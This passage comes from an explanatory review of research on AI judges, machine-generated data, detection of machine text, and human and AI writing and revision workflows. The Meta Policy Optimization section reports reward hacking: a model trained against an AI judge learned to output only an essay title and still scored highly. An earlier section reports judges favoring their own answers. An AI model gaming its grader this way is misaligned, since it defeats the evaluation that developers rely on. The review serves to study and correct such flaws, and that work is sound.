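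Two random orderings of 13 systems share d/13 of their top *d* on average, which gives an overlap of about a third with these weights. People agreed with each other only moderately more than that, and models' agreement with people exceeded chance by about half as much. The largest models averaged 0.48, fairly close to the human figure, while those with 10 to 40 billion parameters averaged 0.37. Some of the gap may also come from the format, since people ranked all 13 answers at once and the models compared two at a time.

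### Self-preference or better answers?

GPT-4 chose its own answer in 78 percent of comparisons and ChatGPT chose its own in 58 percent, compared with about 24 percent for random choice. Self-preference is the hardest of the six scores to interpret because GPT-4 was the strongest model in the group, so a fair judge would also have favored its answers much of the time.

Koo and colleagues reply first that all the models' answers had similar BERTScores, about 0.81 to 0.86. BERTScore compares a text's wording and meaning with a reference, so this is weak evidence of equal quality: an answer can closely resemble the reference and still get the crucial fact wrong. Their second reply is that GPT-4 and ChatGPT each favored their own answers when judging the same pool. They can't both be right when their answers are compared with each other, but most of the comparisons were with weaker models' answers,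 and each could deserve to win those.

Nine of the 16 models picked their own answers more often when those answers were longer. Longer answers may contain more useful detail, so this preference may partly reflect quality rather than bias. A better test would have people judge the same pairs and measure how much more often each model picks its own answers than people pick them.

GPT-4's measured self-preference fell from 0.78 to 0.06 when the prompt included real names, probably because of how it was scored. The researchers checked for self-preference only where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, and with names GPT-4 did so in just 21 percent of pairs.

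### Attempts to reduce the biases, and later evidence

Changing the prompt did not reliably reduce bias. When Koo and colleagues asked judges to consider accuracy, factuality and helpfulness as well as coherence, GPT-4's order bias fell from 0.17 to 0.14, but Vicuna's rose from 0.32 to 0.52. Allowing ties cut the order bias of Cohere's model from 0.33 to 0.08 and hardly changed that of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Vicuna declared a tie in 99 percent of cases, which removed the bias only because it almost never chose between responses. Larger versions of Llama 2 were less biased on most measures, but larger versions of Vicuna showed more order and length bias.

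All these models are now old, and the researchers expected the scores to become outdated quickly, but the concern about bias remains. *EvoRS* (2026), a study of reward systems that change during training, treats systematic bias in AI judges as an established problem and argues that accuracy on a fixed test is not enough. As a model trains against a judge, its responses become less like the ones developers used to test the judge, often shifting toward whatever the judge overrates.

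In one setup, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters against a judge of the same size. At the model's highest-rated point, 94 percent of its stored outputs shared the same opening line. This was a surface check of one configuration, but it illustrates Kang's worry about uniform output better than any CoBBLEr score does. A judge that sees only two responses at a time can't detect that thousands of others begin identically.

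### Data that models make for other models

AI judgments are one kind of machine-made data. Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, compared five kinds with human equivalents, using models of the ChatGPT generation:

- task labels, such as whether a post is offensive;
- preferences between two texts;
- instructions for training chatbots;
- simulated conversations between two AI agents;
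- free-form text, such as answers and social media posts.

They distinguish first-order from second-order effects. A first-order effect is a difference in the data itself, often called an artifact in this field. If human annotators split 60–40 over a joke and a model labels it "offensive" every time, the lost minority view is a first-order effect. A second-order effect occurs when a classifier trained on the model's labels performs differently from one trained on the human labels. The researchers looked for second-order effects in every kind of data except simulated conversations.

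Das and colleagues report that the models tended to miss minority perspectives and complex preferences, and that the text they generated often lacked humor and sarcasm. Models trained on data with such artifacts performed worse. This supports Kang's concern about errors circulating between generators and judges, though the researchers call their work a "preliminary examination" that favors breadth over depth.

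Their published examples also show why a difference from human data is not always a mistake. In one example, though, the GPT judge was plainly wrong. The question was whether people in Korea under Japanese rule watched the television show *Iron Chef*. The reference answer explains that the first televisions went on sale in 1946 and that the show began in 1993. People preferred GPT-4's answer, which was "no", while the GPT judge chose one claiming that Koreans had watched a local version.

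In another example, the task is to estimate how many people agree with the statement "It is wrong to be racist to other people". The human label is "people occasionally think this" and the GPT label is "common belief", which looks like the better estimate. If researchers counted every difference from human labels as an artifact, they would penalize a model for avoiding an annotator's error, so they need some independent check on which label is right. No such check exists for contested opinions, and there the data should preserve the distribution of human answers.

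### From a text to a set of motifs

Differences between human and machine writing can also lie in how a text is organized. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Threads of Subtlety*, again with texts from models of the ChatGPT era. They drew on rhetorical structure theory, which describes how each part of a text relates to the others. Take the sentence "The bus was late because it had broken down, so I walked." The analysis goes roughly as follows:

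1. A program called a discourse parser splits the text into clause-like units: the bus was late, it had broken down, I walked.
2. It joins neighboring units and names the relation between them. The breakdown is the *cause* of the delay.
3. It treats the joined units as one block and links that block to its neighbor. The delay and its cause together have a *result*, the walk. Repeating this step produces a tree that covers the whole document.
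4. The researchers convert the tree into a hypergraph, a network in which one link can connect several units or contain other links. This preserves the nesting.
5. They search many texts for small patterns that recur, such as a cause nested inside a result. These are the motifs.

A classifier can then use the frequency of each motif, together with the words, to decide whether a person or a model wrote the text. Adding discourse features improved detection, including on paraphrased texts and texts unlike the training data, probably because paraphrasing replaces words but usually keeps the order of the argument. Motifs varied by subject area in both human and model texts, but human texts were more varied in structure.

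This variety describes a collection of texts, so it is less useful for judging a single author. A person who has learned a rigid essay format may well produce the same motifs as a machine. The method also depends on the parser, whose mistakes carry over into the motifs.

Evidence from other groups supports the idea that structure separates human from machine writing, at least for models of that period. Tian, Pan and Peng (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Long-Form Content with Latent-Space Variables*, found that GPT-4 chose and connected events differently from people, regardless of the generation settings. However, *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) shows that even fully machine-written texts can contain stretches that are hard to tell from human writing, which makes detection harder. It proposes filtering out those stretches before running a detector. Neither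 paper settles whether discourse motifs still distinguish the writing of the strongest 2026 models from human writing, and developers now have a way to remove this signal through training.

### Rewarding human-like structure

If a classifier can tell human structure from machine structure, its output can serve as a reward for training a model to write more like a person. The Minnesota group helped develop this approach. *Align to Structure* (Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) uses two alternative reward models, one that scores surface features that make a text readable and another that uses discourse motifs to score its overall organization. The training spreads credit across individual tokens (words or parts of words), so the model gets more specific feedback than a single grade for the whole essay. On tasks such as writing essays and summarizing long documents, the method outperformed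 both standard models and models trained with RLHF.

This fits Kang's aim of bringing models closer to human writing, but it makes the motifs less useful for detection. It also rewards models for resembling finished human texts, not for learning how people plan and revise. If the reward favors the most typically human motifs, a model could learn one convincing structure and repeat it, losing the variety that sets human writing apart.

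### Changing the criteria during training

*Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), a method for dealing with models that have learned to exploit an AI judge's criteria. The judge grades the model's work against a rubric, and a second AI model revises the rubric. The researchers compare the model in training to a student, the judge to a junior instructor, and the second AI model to a senior instructor.

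At regular intervals, the senior model receives a sample of tasks, the student's responses, the scores and the current rubric. It looks for inaccurate scores and loopholes, then adds or sharpens criteria and adjusts the scoring scale. It does this separately for each sampled response and merges the results into one new rubric. In the essay experiment, the senior model revised the rubric 40 times, but most of the meaningful changes came in the first five to ten rounds.

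The student model was Qwen2-1.5B, and the instructors were Qwen2.5 models with 32 or 72 billion parameters. In a comparison run with a fixed rubric written by experts and the 72-billion-parameter model as judge, the student learned to output only a title, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity: A Dilemma of Progress and Responsibility", and often scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Two repeat runs also failed. Students trained with MPO also produced titles alone and sometimes answered in Chinese, but the revised rubrics stopped this.

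GPT-4o then compared the finished essays in pairs, and the researchers used the results to calculate Elo ratings, the system used in chess. With the larger judge, MPO scored 1,244, compared with 1,111 for the same starting rubric without changes, which implies that MPO's essay would win about 68 percent of the time. In a separate comparison, MPO scored 1,064, compared with 1,003 for a rubric that researchers had refined by hand over more than 60 training runs. Saving that labor may be the method's clearest practical benefit.

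Gains on other tasks were smaller. Accuracy rose from 48.8 percent with the fixed starting rubric to 50.4 percent with MPO on competition mathematics, and from 63.8 to 68.6 percent on everyday moral dilemmas. As in *Prefer to Classify*, accuracy on the dilemmas only means agreement with a collective verdict, here a community's view of who was in the wrong.

*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, a later paper, takes the idea of changing criteria further. A model learns to write criteria for each question and is rewarded when they lead a small, fixed judge to rank two responses correctly. MPO's senior instructor has no comparable test, and it comes from the same model family as the judge it corrects, so the two may miss the same problems.

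MPO's evaluation has the problem that CoBBLEr identified. On summaries of legislation, MPO came first on ROUGE, which measures overlap with human-written summaries. GPT-4o instead preferred a model trained with a rubric that GPT-4o had helped write, by 1,149 to 1,079. Kim and colleagues suspect that the judge favored its own criteria, but they did not test this. GPT-4o also rated the essays, with no human ratings for comparison, even though Kang argues in his research statement against treating AI judges as "neutral measurement instruments".

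## How people write, revise and review, and how AI could help them

Kang has collected records of expert work since he was a doctoral student. He began with peer review, in which experts explain in writing what they think of each other's papers.

### Predicting reviewers' decisions

Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018) released the first public research dataset of peer reviews in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*. It contains 14,784 computer science papers and 10,770 reviews. The reviews cover only about 3,000 of the papers, and the other 11,778 are arXiv preprints without reviews. About 85 percent of the reviews come from NeurIPS, which published reviews only for papers it accepted.

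Authors rarely announce a rejection, so the researchers had to infer 8,887 of the decisions. They labeled a preprint "probably rejected" if its authors posted it within a month of a major conference deadline and it never appeared at any of the target conferences. They checked 364 preprints whose authors mentioned an acceptance and found one wrong label. Because this check covered only accepted papers, it can't detect preprints that were labeled "probably rejected" but never submitted.

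The first task was to predict from a draft whether a conference would accept it. The classifiers used simple features, such as the length of the title, the number of equations and the words in the abstract. For ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the best classifier was right 65.3 percent of the time, compared with 57.6 percent for predicting that every paper would be rejected. If the ICLR test set was the stated 5 percent of the data, it held only about 20 papers, so the gain was one or two papers. For three groups of preprints, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 6.8 percentage points.

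The most useful single feature for ICLR was whether the paper had an appendix. Removing this feature lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 3.8 for the number of theorems and 3.5 for whether the abstract mentioned "state of the art". Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their models cannot assess the quality of the research. Thorough papers may well have more appendices, but adding an appendix does not improve the research, and a conference that relied on such a classifier would reward papers for resembling accepted ones.

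The second task was to predict the scores from 1 to 5 that reviewers give for seven aspects of a paper, including clarity, originality and impact. For ICLR, two of the researchers inferred these scores from the text of the reviews. On the four aspects where scores varied most, a neural network given the start of the paper and the start of the review did better than always guessing the average score, but the average improvement was slight. The task is also easier than reviewing, because the model is given part of the review.

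At ACL, an NLP conference, reviewers' overall recommendations had a correlation of 0.59 with their scores for substance (the amount of work) and 0.42 with clarity, but only 0.08 with originality and 0.01 with soundness. The sample was small (275 reviews) and included only people who agreed to share their work. Still, a model that learned to imitate these reviewers would also learn their priorities, which may not be desirable.

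Review decisions are also predictable only up to a point. In 2014, the NeurIPS organizers sent a tenth of submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on more than a quarter of them. An acceptance is a little like a majority label, since a different panel might have decided otherwise. Kang and colleagues suggest that good predictions could reduce the number of reviewers some papers need. But with fewer reviewers, a wrong prediction would be less likely to be noticed, as it would when predicted disagreement is used to justify using fewer annotators.

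In *NLPeer*, Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2022) later argued that the field lacked clearly licensed review data, and released a corpus of more than 5,000 papers and 11,000 reviews from five venues. One of their tasks, guiding reviewers as they skim a paper, is closer to Kang's present aim of helping experts than predicting reviewers' verdicts is.

### Modeling several styles at once

Kang's doctoral work also covered how writing varies from person to person. *(Male, Bachelor) and (Female, Ph.D) have different connotations* (Kang, Gangal and Hovy, 2019) introduced PASTEL, a dataset of about 41,000 sentences in which different people express the same content. It records each writer's gender, age, country, politics, education and ethnicity. If most of the women in a dataset have doctorates and most of the men do not, a classifier trained to recognize women's writing might learn to recognize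 academic writing instead. With PASTEL, researchers can hold education fixed while they study gender.

*Style is NOT a single variable* (Kang and Hovy, 2019; published at ACL in 2021) extended this idea to 15 styles in a benchmark called xSLUE. Kang and Hovy use "style" broadly, to include formality, politeness, emotion and offense as well as traits of the writer. They model these styles together because the styles tend to occur together. An angry message is often impolite and offensive too, and a classifier that learns only one style can't use the others as clues.

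They ran their joint classifier on a million tweets and measured which styles coincided. Impoliteness had a correlation of 0.63 with negative sentiment and 0.21 with positive sentiment. The sizes are hard to interpret because politeness also correlated positively with positive sentiment (0.58), which would be impossible if "polite" and "impolite" were exact opposites. The correlations also describe a classifier's predictions, which may coincide because it relies on the same words for both styles. But human ratings of generated text showed a similar pattern. Raters gave text meant to be polite and positive 3.11 out of 5 for appropriate style, and text meant to be impolite and positive 2.45.

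Training a model on all the styles together, rather than training the same kind of model on each style separately, raised the average score (mostly F1) from 64.2 to 65.9. The best separately trained model of any kind scored 64.9, about one point below the joint model. Kang and Hovy also had crowd workers label 500 texts for all 15 styles. On those texts, the joint model's score fell to 40.7, still slightly ahead of the alternatives.

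The benchmark's labels for these 500 texts omit the kind of disagreement that Kang later set out to preserve. Five annotators labeled each text, and the researchers kept the majority label and dropped ties. Annotators agreed well about sentiment (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less about offense (0.41).

### One sentence, four versions

Du, Raheja and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text*, turned to how a text changes between drafts. Their dataset, IteraTeR, contains 31,631 revisions of paper abstracts, Wikipedia articles and news stories, each pairing one version with the next. Annotators labeled 4,018 individual edits by their apparent purpose:

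- **Clarity (40 percent):** making the text more concise or readable.
- **Fluency (23 percent):** fixing grammar.
- **Meaning changed (22 percent):** adding or updating information.
- **Coherence (10 percent):** improving the links between ideas.
- **Style (3 percent):** expressing the writer's preferences, such as tone.

The remaining edits fit none of these. One sentence from an abstract went through the following versions:

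1. It began as "The proposed annotation process is also language and domain independent."
2. The writers changed "process" to "approach" (clarity) and added that the method was "currently applied for Brazilian Portuguese" (meaning changed).
3. They put this qualification in parentheses and replaced "nevertheless, it was currently" with "although it has been" (clarity).
4. They took the parentheses out again (fluency) and wrote "nevertheless it is currently customized for Brazilian Portuguese" (coherence).

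The word "nevertheless" disappeared and then came back, so revision isn't always steady progress. The last edit is hard to label because it arguably changed the meaning. A method "customized" for Portuguese sounds less general than one "applied" to it. Annotators often disagreed about such cases, and for 1,023 of the 1,601 clarity edits, at least one of the three chose another label. Unlike the xSLUE benchmark, IteraTeR includes every annotator's vote.

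Du and colleagues trained models to revise text, and the models generally did better when their training data included the purpose of each edit. Even the best model was still far behind people. When linguists compared 30 of its revisions with the human ones, they preferred the human version in 83 percent of cases and the model's in 7 percent. Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (2026).

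### Do people and AI edit better together?

Kang writes in his research statement that human–AI editing "consistently outperforms either working alone". The main evidence comes from *Read, Revise, Repeat* (Du, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which presents a system that revises a document in rounds. One classifier decides which sentences need an edit, and another picks the purpose of each edit. A language model then rewrites those sentences, and a person accepts or rejects each suggestion. The next round starts from the text with only the accepted edits, and the process stops after three rounds or when the system suggests no more edits.

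Three linguists used the system on 30 documents. They also judged edits by the documents' human writers, without knowing which edits came from the system and which from the writers. In the first round they accepted 49 percent of the system's edits and 52 percent of the writers'. The system did slightly better than the writers in the second round (67 percent against 62) and clearly worse in the third (57 against 70). Acceptance is a rough measure of quality, though. The linguists rejected nearly half of the writers' first-round edits, perhaps because they didn't know the subjects well enough to see the reasons for them.

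In a separate and more direct test of Kang's claim, three other people compared the final versions of ten paper abstracts with versions that human writers had produced, on a scale from 0 to 1. Documents that the system revised with a linguist's approval averaged 0.68, and those it revised alone averaged 0.28. On these ten abstracts, the system did better with a linguist than alone, and with a linguist it generally did better than the human writers too.

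This supports Kang's claim, but it is too little evidence for the word "consistently". The test covered one kind of document, and the human versions came from the original authors, who were often updating their findings rather than polishing their prose. The linguists didn't revise the same abstracts without the system, so the test can't separate the benefit of the suggestions from that of having a linguist. The linguists rated the system 3.00 out of 5 for productivity and 2.33 for satisfaction, though with only three users these ratings mean little.

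Kang cites two other papers for the claim. One is about an editing model called CoEdIT, and the other is about people and AI building taxonomies together, which is a different task from revising text. A follow-up from his own group complicates the claim. In *Improving Iterative Text Revision by Learning Where to Edit*, Kim, Du and colleagues (2022) trained an improved system on data from other editing tasks, and evaluators preferred its edits to human ones in every round. The study did not test whether adding a person would have improved the results further. As models get better, a person who can only accept or reject suggestions has fewer bad ones to catch, and may start to reject good ones.

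### Four months of keystrokes

IteraTeR compares saved versions, so it misses anything a writer typed and deleted between them. *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded these intermediate edits with a browser extension for Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. Over four months, ten graduate students in computer science made 61,504 edits while writing five papers. Annotators labeled each edit with one of 15 purposes, grouped into planning, implementation and revision.

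Producing new text took up about 40 percent of the writing time, and planning only about 8 percent. The students constantly switched between activities, and 57 percent of their working sessions involved at least three purposes. The figure for planning is low partly because the extension could not record conversations, outlines on paper or drafts in other programs. For four of the five papers, it also recorded only one of the three or four authors.

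Le and colleagues then tested whether models could predict a writer's next purpose from the current text. GPT-5, without training on the data, had a weighted F1 score of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Text production accounts for 57 percent of all edits, so always guessing it would score about 0.42 if the test set had the same mix. BERT and RoBERTa, two much smaller and older models, reached 0.64 after training on the data. However, the researchers split the edits into training and test sets at random. Edits made seconds apart have almost the same text and usually the same purpose, so the 0.64 may partly reflect overlap between the two sets.

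In the most important experiment for Kang's program, models wrote on their own. Le and colleagues trained a copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the students' edits. The original and the trained copy both started from the abstracts of four award-winning papers and revised each abstract 100 times, choosing a purpose before each revision. The trained copy was more like the students in one respect, in that it moved between planning, writing and revising, while the original tended to stay in one stage.

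However, all three human evaluators preferred the original model's final texts to the trained model's for fluency and coherence. They judged that about 38 of the original's 100 revisions matched their stated purpose, compared with 16 for the trained model, which once chose "idea generation" but deleted the abstract. The evaluators even found the original's overall process more human-like.

According to Kang's statement, training on this data improves "alignment and writing quality". The automatic measures offer some support, since the trained model used a more varied vocabulary and stayed slightly closer to the topic, but the human ratings contradict the claim about quality. The experiment shows that a model can reproduce the pattern of human work without the judgment behind it. It doesn't rule out that process data is useful, because the model was small, went through the data only once in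 training, and learned from isolated edits rather than connected sequences.

### Law students and AI on the same case

*LawFlow* (Das, Le and colleagues, 2025) studied how people advise a client who wants to start a small business. The task included interviewing the client, recommending a type of company and drafting its operating agreement. The participants were law students, though Kang describes them as lawyers, and computer science students played the clients. The researchers collected 20 simulated cases, with sessions averaging 101 minutes, and analyzed the latest ten. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, provided most of the funding.

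They gave the same cases to two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and asked them to choose one step after another. Both the students and the models worked from a plan that law faculty and students had helped write.

| Average per case | Law students | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Times they looped back to earlier steps | 13.4 | 0.4 |
| Visits to each step | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Switches between parts of the task | 12.8 | 5.3 |
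| Share of planned steps carried out | 53% | 77% |

The students skipped steps that seemed irrelevant and went back when they learned something new. The models worked through the plan in order, and o1 in particular spent effort on tax questions that hardly mattered in these cases. However, the students varied widely in how often they went back. The models also only chose the next step and imagined the client's replies, while the students had a real person who could surprise them. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts may have caused some of the models' rigidity.

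The students' way of working was not clearly better. Kang notes that people sometimes repeat inefficient steps. A law professor compared AI and student drafts in two cases and preferred the AI's draft in one. It was clearer and more complete, and it included provisions for the owners' children that the student had missed. Two cases are too few to establish which method is better, but they show that an orderly process unlike a person's can produce a good document.

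The models were also somewhat useful as reviewers. One correctly flagged that a student's agreement lacked a method for valuing an owner's share in a sale. It also flagged the requirement for unanimous decisions as a problem, but the professor and the student both defended it because the company had only two members and the requirement would force them to talk to each other.

Das and colleagues propose tools that follow this division of labor. A lawyer would set the main goals and an AI would fill in a checklist. During drafting, the AI would comment on the text but rewrite it only if asked. The researchers also trained a small model to flag steps that differ from how people usually work. It learned from only eight human workflows, so it might flag a good approach that none of those cases needed. They present the flags as prompts for reflection, but a nervous junior lawyer may take them as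 errors. The tool fits awkwardly with Kang's worry that AI flattens differences between people.

### Assisting experts or automating their work

Kang said in March 2026 that models struggle with long-horizon reasoning, but by that September AI systems could sustain long reasoning in at least one field, mathematics. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI published a solution that month to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the computer-checked proof, which shows that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

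Mathematics is well suited to automation, though, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Agents can therefore try thousands of approaches without anyone having to read the failures. A lawyer has no such check for an operating agreement, and a weak clause may go unnoticed until the owners have a dispute years later.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported that month that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. This fits Kang's view of AI as a partner, but the figure doesn't show how much the people did, since a one-line instruction and a day of corrections could both count as steering.

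The figure also doesn't show that people stayed involved because the models reasoned poorly. Programmers can test whether code runs, but someone has to decide what it should do. Similarly, whether the owners of the two-member company in LawFlow should need each other's consent depends on what they want from the business, so even a model with better long-horizon reasoning would have to ask them.
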